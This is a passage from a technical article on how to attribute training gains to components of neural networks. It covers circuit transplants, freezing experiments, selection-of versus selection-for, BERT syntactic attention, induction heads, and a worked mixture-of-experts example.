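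The title's ecological comparison has weaker support. Ding and colleagues first tried to fit the signals over time with equations of the Lotka–Volterra type, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In these equations, the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. The fit was close, but it had too many free parameters, and when they used it to calculate a whole training trajectory, errors accumulated until the calculation became unstable. A simpler linear equation worked well:

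$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

where x_i is the signal of frequency i, α_ij is the effect of frequency j on it, and b_i is a constant. A negative α_ij can be read as competition, and some of the fitted values are negative. But many smooth curves fit an equation like this, and changing one signal and checking the predicted effect on the others would be a better test of competition. The circles also depend on each other. With all but one or two circles removed, the network couldn't do the task well, and it needed three to bring the loss close to zero.

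Much of the pressure on the circles comes from weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. Ding and colleagues set it high. Without it, all the frequencies survived, and the network failed on new sums. Their results come from one artificial task in which the researchers could list every candidate in advance. Nobody can yet make such a list for most abilities of a language model.

### Moving later weights into an earlier checkpoint

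In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how circuits develop in language models with up to a billion parameters. They used the name task from the GPT-2 experiments, in which the right answer is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance on this task. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name on only 31.7 per cent of prompts, although its general loss was falling steadily. The same dip appeared in all nine additional runs they checked, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights.

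At the low point, a group of attention heads copies the repeated name, "John", towards the output. Replacing these heads' output with an average from other prompts improved the model's preference for the right name. Another head later learns to lower the repeated name's score. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head gave the second "John" less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000 and 85 per cent at step 3,000.

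To test whether the suppressing head's learning could account for the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged. The table gives the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one.

| Model size | Lead at the low point | Lead after the transplant | Share of the final improvement | Prompts right after the transplant |
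|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Transplanting one head's learned weights was enough to turn a wrong preference into a right one on most prompts. Because the weights came from the same run, the transplant probably avoids much of the mismatch that Singh and colleagues found between networks with different starts.

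A transplant can also help simply by disturbing something harmful. In the smallest model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal state at the second "John" with random noise in three layers. This raised the lead from −0.753 to 0.167, more than half the rise the transplant produced. Noise in three layers is a much larger disturbance than new weights in one head, but the result shows that the procedure needs a comparison with other heads, which is why Dahiya and Blondin include transplants into unrelated heads as a control.

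The donor weights also had about 140,000 more training steps than the model that received them. The model recovered long before the donor checkpoint, so transplanting weights from a checkpoint just after the recovery would better test what ended the dip.

The transplant doesn't show whether the head had to change. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, replacing the head's output with an average lowered the lead by 2.66, but the model still got 78 per cent of prompts right. Freezing the head at step 2,000 and continuing training would show whether other heads could produce the recovery without it. The transplant also doesn't explain why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is a copied name to suppress, and say that testing this would require changing the data or intervening during training.

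### When other parts compensate

The main objection to altering a training run is that changing one part also changes how the others learn. If one part can't learn, the gradients for the other parts start to differ from those in the original run, and those parts may reach the same result in a different way.

In Singh and colleagues' ordinary training run, several second-layer heads became induction heads. The strongest could reach about 98 per cent accuracy alone, and so could the others together without it. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, with only that head active in the layer. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the network with all eight. The head that formed second in the ordinary run was the third slowest when it trained alone. The single-head runs therefore showed what each head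 could learn, but not the order in which the heads learned when trained together.

A failed run is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. If training fails when expert 5 is frozen but succeeds when a similar expert is frozen, that is strong evidence that expert 5 had to change for training to succeed, at least with that training recipe. If training succeeds with expert 5 frozen, expert 5 may still have accounted for all of the improvement in the original run. Lan and colleagues' experiment gives reason for the same caution, because the other layers learned differently when the first layer was frozen.

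One control that reduces this problem is to measure how long the altered run takes to reach a given loss, as well as its final score, because compensation often takes time. In the single-head runs, comparing only final accuracy would have shown almost no difference.

Researchers can also freeze the component for a short period, starting from a checkpoint just before the improvement. Over one small step of plain gradient descent, the other parts make the same updates whether or not the component is frozen, so freezing it removes roughly the share of the improvement that Loss Change Allocation would assign to it. Longer freezes give the other parts more time to compensate, and trying several lengths shows when they begin to do so.

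If other components are likely substitutes, it makes sense to freeze them too, first separately and then together with the component. If the joint freeze lowers performance far more than the separate freezes added together, that suggests the parts can replace each other. It also helps to ablate the same components in the original and altered models. If arithmetic depends on expert 5 in the original model and on expert 2 in the altered one, the altered model learned a different solution.

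Finally, researchers can take the finished model from the original run and restore the component's starting weights. The other parts cannot compensate through training, but they have adapted to the trained version of the component, so this test tends to exaggerate the component's importance, whereas freezing tends to understate it. Suppose freezing expert 5 throughout training lowers the arithmetic score by 1 point, and restoring its starting weights at the end lowers it by 8. The original model then relies on what expert 5 learned, but the rest of the model could have learned most of it instead.

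## Separating favoured features from by-products

Freezing and clamping show whether a component had to change, but one component can carry several features that always appear together. Suppose every sum in the training data ends in an equals sign, and expert 5's responses to digits and to equals signs grow together during training. Training may have favoured both responses for their effects, or it may have favoured only the response to digits, and the response to equals signs grew because the same weights produce it.

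### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained this difference in 1984 with a child's sorting toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as several platforms, with holes that get narrower towards the base, and balls of different sizes and colours. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection of green balls, because those are the ones that reach the bottom. But only size determines whether a ball fits through the holes. A small red ball would get through and a large green one would not, so there is selection for smallness but not for greenness.

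In biology, selection of a trait means that individuals with it have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, while selection for a trait means that having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better (Sober, 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). Only selection for a trait is causal by definition, so finding a feature in all the successful models is evidence only of selection of that feature, not of selection for it.

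Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection never favours one and not the other. Hearts, for example, both pump blood and make a thumping noise, and on their view natural selection cannot prefer the pumping because it has no mind. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) replies that which trait was favoured is an ordinary causal question. We could ask how well animals would do if their hearts thumped without pumping, or pumped in silence. Geneticists do something similar with two genes that always occur together, by knocking out one, then the other, then both.

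In a neural network we can also look at the mechanism itself. Let a weight u turn an input x into two features, A = ux and B = kux, where k is fixed, and let the output be pA + qB. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the slope for u is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \delta\,x\,(p + qk)$$

The p comes from the path through A, and the qk comes from the path through B. If q is zero, B grows whenever u grows but doesn't help make u grow, just as being green doesn't help a ball get through a hole.

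The holes in the toy never learn to respond to colour, but if q can change, gradient descent will begin to use B even if B started as a by-product. This is because the slope for q is δB, which is not zero when B is active and the loss has a slope. Whether training favours a feature for its effect can therefore change between step 1,000 and step 100,000.

If A and B rise and fall together on every example, usage logs can't separate them. The regressions biologists use to study selection can't either, because they need some individuals that have one trait without the other.

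### Spandrels and vestigial structures

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the architectural term "spandrel" for features that look designed but began as side effects. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between rounded arches that support a dome, and anyone who puts a dome on such arches creates them. In St Mark's in Venice, they hold mosaics that fit so well that the spaces could seem designed for them. A vestigial structure, such as the human tailbone, differs from a spandrel because it was once useful and no longer is.

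A feature can also look functional simply because researchers recognise it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) examined a model trained on gene activity, in which some attention heads seemed to track which genes regulate which. Zeroing the top five of these heads did not change the model's score in a test based on gene perturbations. Redundancy could explain this result too, but the only remaining reason to think the heads mattered for this test is that they seemed to track gene regulation.

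Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure isn't necessarily useful just because removing it hurts the model, though many researchers draw that conclusion. A structure may develop early and become vestigial, while other parts come to produce and cancel information around it. Suppose a head adds 3 to some signal on every input, and a later layer has learned to subtract 3. The two cancel out, but removing only the head leaves the signal off by 3 on every input, so the model's predictions may collapse.

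Chen and colleagues cite research on neurons that respond mainly to one class of input. By controlling this selectivity during training, researchers found that it was often harmful. A follow-up study found that networks needed it only briefly, early in training.

### The measure and the penalty

Chen and colleagues tested whether a recognisable structure had mattered for learning by changing how much of it a model could develop. They used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads each specialise in one grammatical relation. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

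Their measure treats each head as a guesser. For word i, head h guesses the word j with which it exchanges the most attention in either direction:

$$\text{guess}_h(i) = \arg\max_j\, \max\big(\alpha^{(h)}_{ij},\, \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\big)$$

where α_ij is the attention weight between words i and j. For each grammatical relation, they keep the head that guesses best. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words for which these heads find the right grammatical parent, on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*.

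To control the structure, they added a term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \Big(\max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\Big)$$

Here D(i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, according to an automatic parser, and h runs over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative λ rewards it.

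### Two abrupt transitions

In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. To date the changes within that drop, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a measure f speeds up most:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\, \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. The attachment score broke first and then levelled off. The second break was in BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences of which only one is acceptable, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The order was the same in three runs with different random seeds. Both breaks remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so they are not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

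The order suggests that the structure led to the ability, but both could have come from a third change. The runs with altered losses test this. The table gives averages over three seeds. The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language tasks, before testing it.

| Run | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
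|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Promoting the structure lowered the loss early on but made the model much worse later, without clearly improving its grammar. Suppressing it throughout training removed both breaks and lowered the BLiMP score.

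The suppressed model still scored above chance on BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.50. Its margin over chance was about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's at 100,000 steps and about half at 300,000. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of these abilities.

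The promoted runs suggest that the penalty did not harm grammar just by making the model worse overall, since their loss was even higher than that of the penalised runs, yet their BLiMP score did not fall. Shifting the structure's onset also shifted the grammatical break, which always came afterwards.

### Why suppressing it briefly helped

With the structure suppressed, the loss dropped at about step 6,000, well before the steep drop in ordinary training, and the suppressed model performed better for a while. Chen and colleagues infer that it had learned another useful strategy sooner, which they describe as using distant words relevant to the meaning. Its early gains were in predicting hidden words from long stretches of text, and its attention depended less on how near a word was.

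Both strategies lower the loss. A word 30 places back may show that the text is about birds, which helps in guessing a hidden noun. It helps less in choosing between "themselves" and "himself", which requires finding one particular noun. The strategies probably compete because a head's attention weights from any one word add up to one, so putting more weight on a grammatical neighbour leaves less for words further away.

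Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps let the grammatical structure form sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Lifting it during the other strategy's transition produced the worst models. When the penalty stayed on much longer, the attachment score never spiked.

The benefit of brief suppression is small. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75 with suppression and 1.77 without it, and by 300,000 steps the difference had disappeared. Chen and colleagues suppressed for 3,000 steps because that gave the best loss among the lengths they tried, which makes the benefit look larger than it is.

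### What else the penalty may have blocked

The penalty applies to attention between grammatically linked words, whatever causes that attention. In "ugly nests", the linked words are next to each other, so a head that attends to the previous word regardless of grammar would put weight on "ugly" and incur the penalty. Linked words are often close together, so the penalty discourages attention to nearby words in general.

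In ordinary BERT the nearest words take most of the attention, but in the suppressed models they did not. The fall in BLiMP scores might therefore come from losing local context, of which grammatical attention is only one part. A good control would put an equally strong penalty on attention between pairs of words that are the same distance apart but not grammatically linked. If BLiMP scores fell as far, the grammatical structure would not be the cause. Chen and colleagues report no such run, but they allow that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure they measured, which seems right.

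The comparison of ordinary runs adds little evidence for or against the structure. Across 25 published BERT models that differ in random seed, the attachment score did not correlate with loss or with BLiMP. The structure could still be necessary, because a correlation appears only if the runs differ enough. Similarly, heart size may not predict survival among healthy adults, even though they all need a working heart to live.

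### Copying and learning from examples

These were small models from 2023 that, unlike today's chatbots, did not predict the next token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to next-token models with a billion parameters. Induction heads, the circuits that continue repeated patterns, appear suddenly in training, at about the same time as models get better at using examples in the prompt. Many researchers took this as a sign that the appearance of induction heads causes the improvement.

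Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying by leaving a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens. By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than in the ordinary model. Only one attention head ever scored above 80 per cent on a measure of induction-style attention, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model.

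They then tested 34 tasks in which the model generates an answer by following examples, such as giving Cairo for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model, and the ability appeared at a similar point in training. Most of the copying transition was therefore unnecessary for this kind of learning. However, a third of the copying ability remained, so copying may still contribute.

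Şahin and colleagues also ran a kind of control that the BERT experiment lacks, leaving out the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the model without copyable tokens.

Leaving tokens out of the loss can teach a model something new. When a token recurs, the loss counts the token after it only if it differs from the one that followed before, so the model learns not to copy. Of the ten heads with the most induction-like attention, six lowered the score of the token an induction head would copy. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the model trained this way scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1. Şahin and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model relies partly on copying answers from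 the prompt. But a model trained to avoid copying has an advantage on such a test even if it is no better at following examples. The main results also come from one seed per condition, though two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

### Promoting a mechanism without making it useful

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention. They mixed short copying exercises into the training text, each a run of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The exercises were frequent at first and faded out by the end. All models of a given size had the same computing budget.

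With the exercises added, induction heads in the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters appeared in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers than with natural text alone. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. In the billion-parameter model, natural text alone produced more induction activity, with positive scores in 12 of the selected heads, compared with 6 when the exercises were added. So Sabry and Belz's general claim that the exercises reliably increase induction activity doesn't hold at the largest size.

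Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured how the score changed on a set of tasks with examples. In the billion-parameter models, removing these heads lowered the score by 19.5 per cent after natural training and by 14.5 per cent after training with forward-copying exercises. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent respectively. They conclude that a mechanism can become more visible without becoming "load-bearing", their term for causally necessary.

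The ablation doesn't show that the extra heads are by-products, because redundancy among them would also reduce the damage from removing them. The measurements are also noisy. In the smallest model with natural training, removing random heads raised the score by 17 per cent. The stronger evidence is that the smaller models gained induction heads but did no better on the tests.

### A procedure for two linked features

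Here, A is the suspected feature and B is its partner. In expert 5, A would be the response to equals signs and B the response to digits. The easiest test is to run the trained model on inputs that separate them, such as word problems with digits and no equals sign, and program code with equals signs and no sums. This shows which feature the model uses now.

To find out what training favoured, researchers have to repeat the training. One way is to retrain on data that separates the features. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the second token follows the first. If feature A doesn't form when feature B is missing, A probably depends on B. But changing the data also changes which features are useful, so researchers can't determine from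 this test alone what training on the original data favoured.

The other way is to keep the data the same and use penalties to suppress A alone, then B alone, then both, as in Sober's example of the two genes. Each penalty needs a matched control, and each run needs several seeds. Afterwards, the researchers lift the penalty on A and continue training. The table shows the expected results. In it, "the gain" means the improvement in arithmetic from ordinary training.

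| Hypothesis | Suppress A | Suppress B | Suppress both | Lift the penalty on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training favours A for its effect | Gain shrinks | A still forms | Gain shrinks at least as much as without A | A returns, and the gain recovers |
| A is a by-product of B | Gain unchanged | A doesn't form | Same gain as without B | A returns if the weights it shares with B still grow; gain unchanged |
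| A and B can replace each other | Gain shrinks slightly | Gain shrinks slightly | Gain shrinks a lot | A may stay away, because B does its work |
| A is vestigial | Slower start, same final gain | A still forms early | Same final gain as without B | A stays away or returns without a further gain |

The third row allows for compensation during training, and it's the reason to suppress both features together.

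Comparing runs with different seeds provides a further check if A forms in only some ordinary runs. If the runs without A do equally well, the model can perform that well without A. If A forms in every run, the comparison can only show whether A consistently appears before the gain.

In the last column, a feature that returns and brings the gain back is much better evidence than one that does not return. After long suppression, BERT's grammatical structure never returned in full, although the models without it had a higher loss. Another strategy had formed first, and training did not replace it. If a feature fails to return, training might still have favoured it if the penalty had ended earlier, so it's worth lifting the penalty at several steps.

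## Working through a two-expert example and deciding the level

Usage, attribution, ablation and altered training often give different results for the same component. In a large model, it is hard to tell whether the results really differ or one of the measurements is wrong. A layer with only two experts is small enough to check every figure by hand.

### One training step

The layer receives a single input, and each expert's output is one adjustable number, 0.9 for expert one and 0.2 for expert two. The router has a score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into gates of 0.7 and 0.3. The target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and training uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5.

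$$y = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.69)^2 = 0.04805$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −0.31. Multiplying this slope by each expert's gate gives that expert's gradient, and the router formula from earlier gives the gradients for the two scores.

| | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert one's output | 0.9 | −0.2170 | 1.0085 |
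| Expert two's output | 0.2 | −0.0930 | 0.2465 |
| Expert one's gate | 0.7 | −0.0456 (score) | 0.7095 |
| Expert two's gate | 0.3 | +0.0456 (score) | 0.2905 |
| Output of the layer | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.7871 |
| Loss | 0.04805 | | 0.02266 |

The loss falls by 0.0254. Both experts end up closer to the target, but expert two's gate falls because its answer is worse than the blend. A usage log would show expert two being used less after a step that improved its answer. Expert one slightly overshoots the target because its gradient comes from the blend's error, so the step would have pushed it higher even if it had started at exactly 1.

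The gate weight overstates expert two's contribution. Expert two has 30 per cent of the weight but supplies only 0.06 of the 0.69 output, or about 9 per cent. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about language models. An expert that the router selects for a token may still output almost nothing.

### Dividing the improvement

In its first-order form, Loss Change Allocation multiplies each parameter's gradient by the resulting change in that parameter. This method attributes a fall in loss of 0.0235 to expert one, 0.0043 to expert two and 0.0021 to the router, or about 79, 14 and 7 per cent of the total.

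These figures add up to 0.0299, which is more than the actual fall of 0.0254. The calculation overestimates the fall by 0.0047 because it assumes that the slope stays at −0.31 throughout the step, when it shrinks to −0.21 as the output approaches the target. It also underestimates the fall by 0.0002, because expert one's gate and output rise together and their product grows slightly more than the separate slopes predict. The three-slope correction that Lan and colleagues use gives the right total here, and the shares still round to 79, 14 and 7.

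The shares depend heavily on where the step starts. Under plain gradient descent, first-order credit is proportional to the square of the gradient, and the two experts' gradients differ only in their gates. Expert one therefore gets (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 times, as much credit as expert two, whatever either outputs. If the gates had started equal, each expert would have received 44.5 per cent and the router 10.9. The shares also depend on the optimiser. If every parameter moved by the same amount, as roughly happens on Adam's first step, expert one would get about 54 per cent, and expert two and the router about 23 each.

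### Removing each expert

The next table shows how much the loss changes when we remove an expert, before and after the training step. Zeroing an expert leaves the other expert's gate unchanged, while masking it rescales the other gate to 1.

| Removal | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Zero expert one | +0.3938 | +0.4083 |
| Zero expert two | +0.0204 | +0.0178 |
| Mask expert one | +0.2720 | +0.2612 |
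| Mask expert two | −0.0431 | −0.0226 |

Zeroing expert two takes 0.06 away from an output that was already too low, so the loss rises. Masking it gives expert one all the weight, which raises the output to 0.9 and lowers the loss. Expert two is useful if its gate has to stay at 0.3, but the layer would do better if the router gave it no weight. Masking expert two before the training step would have lowered the loss by more than the step did.

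Something similar can happen in a full-sized model. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each of the 256 experts in Mixtral contributed to arithmetic, then tested the model on school mathematics problems with experts removed. Removing the lowest contributor raised accuracy slightly above its usual 65 per cent. The paper suggests that the router sometimes chose that expert when another would have been better.

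In the toy layer, whether training reinforced expert two depends on how we measure influence. Its contribution to the output rises from 0.060 to 0.072, so training reinforced it if influence means a change in the output. But the increase in loss from zeroing it falls from 0.0204 to 0.0178, because a given change in the output adds less loss when the output starts nearer the target. Training therefore weakened expert two if influence means a change in the loss. Any report of a rise or fall in influence should name the measure.

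### Freezing each part

In the last set of tests, we repeat the step with one part frozen, then with only that part learning. The percentages are shares of the ordinary gain of 0.0254.

| Part | Gain lost when this part is frozen | Gain when only this part learns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert one | 76% | 81% |
| Expert two | 12% | 17% |
| Router | 6% | 8% |
| Total | 94% | 106% |

The totals do not add up to 100 per cent because all three parts reduce the same error. A part that learns alone works on the whole error, where the loss is steep. Freezing a part measures what it adds after the others have removed some of the error, when there is less to gain.

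The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. According to *Compositional RL* (2026), it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the outcome gets none, and a part's credit in combined games is the sum of its credit in each. Here it again gives 79, 14 and 7 per cent. It requires the result for every combination of parts, which is eight for three parts but far too many to test for hundreds of experts. *SHAPE* (2026), which uses a version of the method to prune experts, therefore relies on an approximation.

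The 76 per cent for expert one applies to a single step. If we keep training with expert one frozen, the other parts take eight steps to reach the loss that the full layer reaches in one, and the loss eventually approaches zero. The loss also approaches zero if we freeze only expert two or only the router, so no single part has to change in the long run. But if only the router can learn, the loss never falls below 0.005, because no blend of 0.9 and 0.2 exceeds 0.9.

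The figures of 79, 76 and 81 per cent for expert one don't conflict. Attribution describes how this run lowered its loss, freezing shows how much of the gain depended on a part changing, and training a part alone shows how much its change could achieve without the others. Ablation instead measures what the layer relies on at one moment, so removing expert one would have raised the loss a lot even without the training step.

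### What the small layer leaves out

The router in this example always uses both experts, so it can only adjust their weights. If we add a third expert that outputs exactly 1 but the router doesn't select it, nothing in the step changes, and no test on the existing parts would reveal what the layer is missing.

The choice of experts matters a great deal in real models. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this in a model that uses eight experts per token. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 49.7 per cent. Sampling experts from the router's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable ones, raised it by 310 per cent. The paper concludes that selection matters about six times as much as weighting. The increases in loss are 0.40 and 1.41 nats, so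 by that measure the ratio is closer to 3.5. The router's 7 per cent in the toy layer is therefore weak evidence of how much routers contribute elsewhere.

The example also keeps the router's input fixed, whereas in a real model that input changes as the earlier layers learn. In *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting models, training the last four blocks of one model along with the router made routing collapse onto a single choice in about 40 steps. In another model, the same procedure left routing almost perfectly balanced.

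### What each hypothesis predicts

In a large model, we usually start with a gain and several possible explanations for it. The table shows what to expect if each explanation is right. "Matched" components are other components of similar size and usage.

| What training reinforced | Usage on fixed text | Attribution | Ablation before and after | Altered training | Comparison across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
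| The whole model | Changes little | Credit is spread widely | Costs rise by similar amounts for matched components | Freezing any one component costs little | The gain recurs, with credit spread widely each time |
| One expert | Steady, or rises as the expert improves | The expert gets much more credit than matched experts | Its cost on the task rises more than for matched experts | Freezing it loses much of the gain, and training it alone gives much of the gain | An expert with the same role appears, perhaps under another number |
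| The router | Tokens move between experts that barely change | The router gets most of the credit | Costs rise for experts that receive more of the tokens | Training the router alone gives most of the gain | Similar tokens change experts |
| A circuit across modules | May not change | Several linked components share the credit | Removing the set costs more than removing a matched random set, and mainly on this task | Training one link gives little, and training all of them gives most of the gain | The same steps appear, perhaps in other components |
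| Something else, with the feature as a by-product | May rise anyway | Shared weights get credit, but the path through the feature gets none | Removing only the feature costs little, unless later layers have adapted to it | Suppressing the feature leaves the gain intact | Some runs have the gain without the feature |

These are tendencies, and redundancy or compensation can hide any of them. Changes in usage are the weakest evidence in the table because they fit so many explanations. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) compared several ways of training a Qwen model on mathematics. All of them concentrated routing on fewer experts than in the original model, and training on reward did so the most. After such a run, some experts will be used more regardless of what training reinforced.

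How far the weights move can't show that training reinforces the router, either. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) reports that in an audio model, training on reward moved the routers about three times as far as the experts in the last layers. It concludes that this training changes routing strategies and leaves the experts' knowledge largely unchanged. That may be true, but a small movement in an expert can change the loss more than a large one in a router. A run with frozen experts would show how much of the gain routing alone can produce.

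A change in routing may start in the layers before the router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that routers are linear maps, so tokens with similar internal representations tend to go to similar experts. They conclude that specialisation comes from the representations, which earlier layers produce. But the router still determines which differences between representations matter. Running the old router on the new representations, and the new router on the old ones, can help separate the router's effect from that of the earlier layers. If the old router sends the new representations to expert 5, the earlier layers changed the routing.

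For a single expert, comparison with other tasks is essential. Dixit and colleagues found an expert in an early Mixtral layer whose removal lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent. Someone who tested only arithmetic might have called it an arithmetic expert, but it was also very important for identifying languages and naming capital cities.

A circuit is harder to identify because there may be more than one good candidate. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits built from different versions of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit built from one version may do poorly on another. So if the arithmetic circuit differs between two checkpoints, it is worth checking that the prompts have the same mix of problems before concluding that training changed the circuit.

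### A by-product that looked like a cause

In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to test the by-product explanation. They further trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 20,000 mathematics examples. In one version, they biased the router's scores towards the original model's choices during training but left the router free to learn. Average accuracy on mathematics tests was 45.8 per cent with the bias, 31.9 with a balancing loss and 29.4 with neither.

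The better models also kept the original model's expert "communities", groups of experts that the router tends to select together. Lee and colleagues call these communities a footprint of the gentle constraint, not the source of the gain, because when they forced the router to follow the old preferences strictly, the communities survived at least as well but performance fell sharply.

This shows that preserving the communities isn't enough, but not that they contribute nothing, because the strict version also sent every token in a question or answer to the same experts, which would probably hurt any model. The listed conditions lack a control that applies a gentle constraint but breaks up the communities. If that did as well as the original method, the case that the communities are a by-product would be much stronger.

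The experiment also suggests trying several strengths of constraint on the router instead of freezing it. Freezing both preserves the old routing and prevents the router from adapting to anything new. Zhang and colleagues also found it too restrictive when training on reward. Varying the strength of the constraint shows whether the gain depends on the old routing or only on avoiding large changes.

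### The order of the tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, and to use each result to reduce the number of components that need expensive ones.

1. **Define the gain.** Choose the checkpoints, the inputs and the measure, and repeat the ordinary run with several seeds. If the gain is no larger than the differences between seeds, stop, because there is nothing to explain yet.
2. **Rule out components.** Use the training code to find out which weights could change, and run every checkpoint on fixed text to find components that are never active on the task. A component with frozen weights may still have gained influence, so it stays on the list if it is active.
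3. **Rank the rest by attribution.** Check that the credits add up to the real change in loss. If that costs too much, a rough screen can help. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues, in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), trained a small adapter on Mixtral's routers and removed the half of the experts whose router weights changed least. The model scored 27.5 per cent on a general test, compared with about 16 after removing experts at random or by the size of their weights. This is evidence for dropping the experts at the bottom of the list, but not for crediting those at the top.
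4. **Ablate the leading candidates at both checkpoints.** Use two kinds of replacement, matched random components and at least one unrelated task. Remove likely substitutes together as well as separately.
5. **Swap parts between the checkpoints.** Put the old router with the new experts, and the new router with the old experts. This needs no further training, but the parts have adapted to their original partners, so a bad result is hard to interpret.
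6. **Repeat the training.** Freeze each remaining candidate, train it alone, and then do the same with pairs or with the whole proposed circuit.
7. **Separate linked features.** Suppress each feature during training, with a matched control. This is necessary only for a claim that training favoured a feature for its effect.

Repeated runs matter most in the last two steps. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) describes two models made by splitting an ordinary language model into experts, using different random seeds. Refitting only the router raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point in one model and lowered it by 0.4 points in the other, although in both the router's choices agreed better with a measure of which experts were important. Results from either model alone would have been misleading about how much the router could improve accuracy.

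Expert numbers are arbitrary, so expert 5 in one run may do the job of expert 12 in another. *PRISM* (2026), a study of vision models, handles this with Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing of the experts in two runs. The runs being compared also need the same amount of repeated data and the same dropout, because *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that removing the typical expert hurt performance more when training data was repeated and less when dropout was used.

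How much testing is needed depends on the claim. Someone who wants to delete unused experts can stop after ablation, as long as they test the deletions together. A claim that an expert had to change needs experiments that alter training. Stopping is also reasonable when the remaining explanations predict the same result for every test the budget allows.

### When several components share the credit

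Sometimes all the tests work and there is still no sensible way to divide the gain. The biologist Richard Lewontin explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, it makes no sense to calculate their shares from the amounts of mortar and brick.

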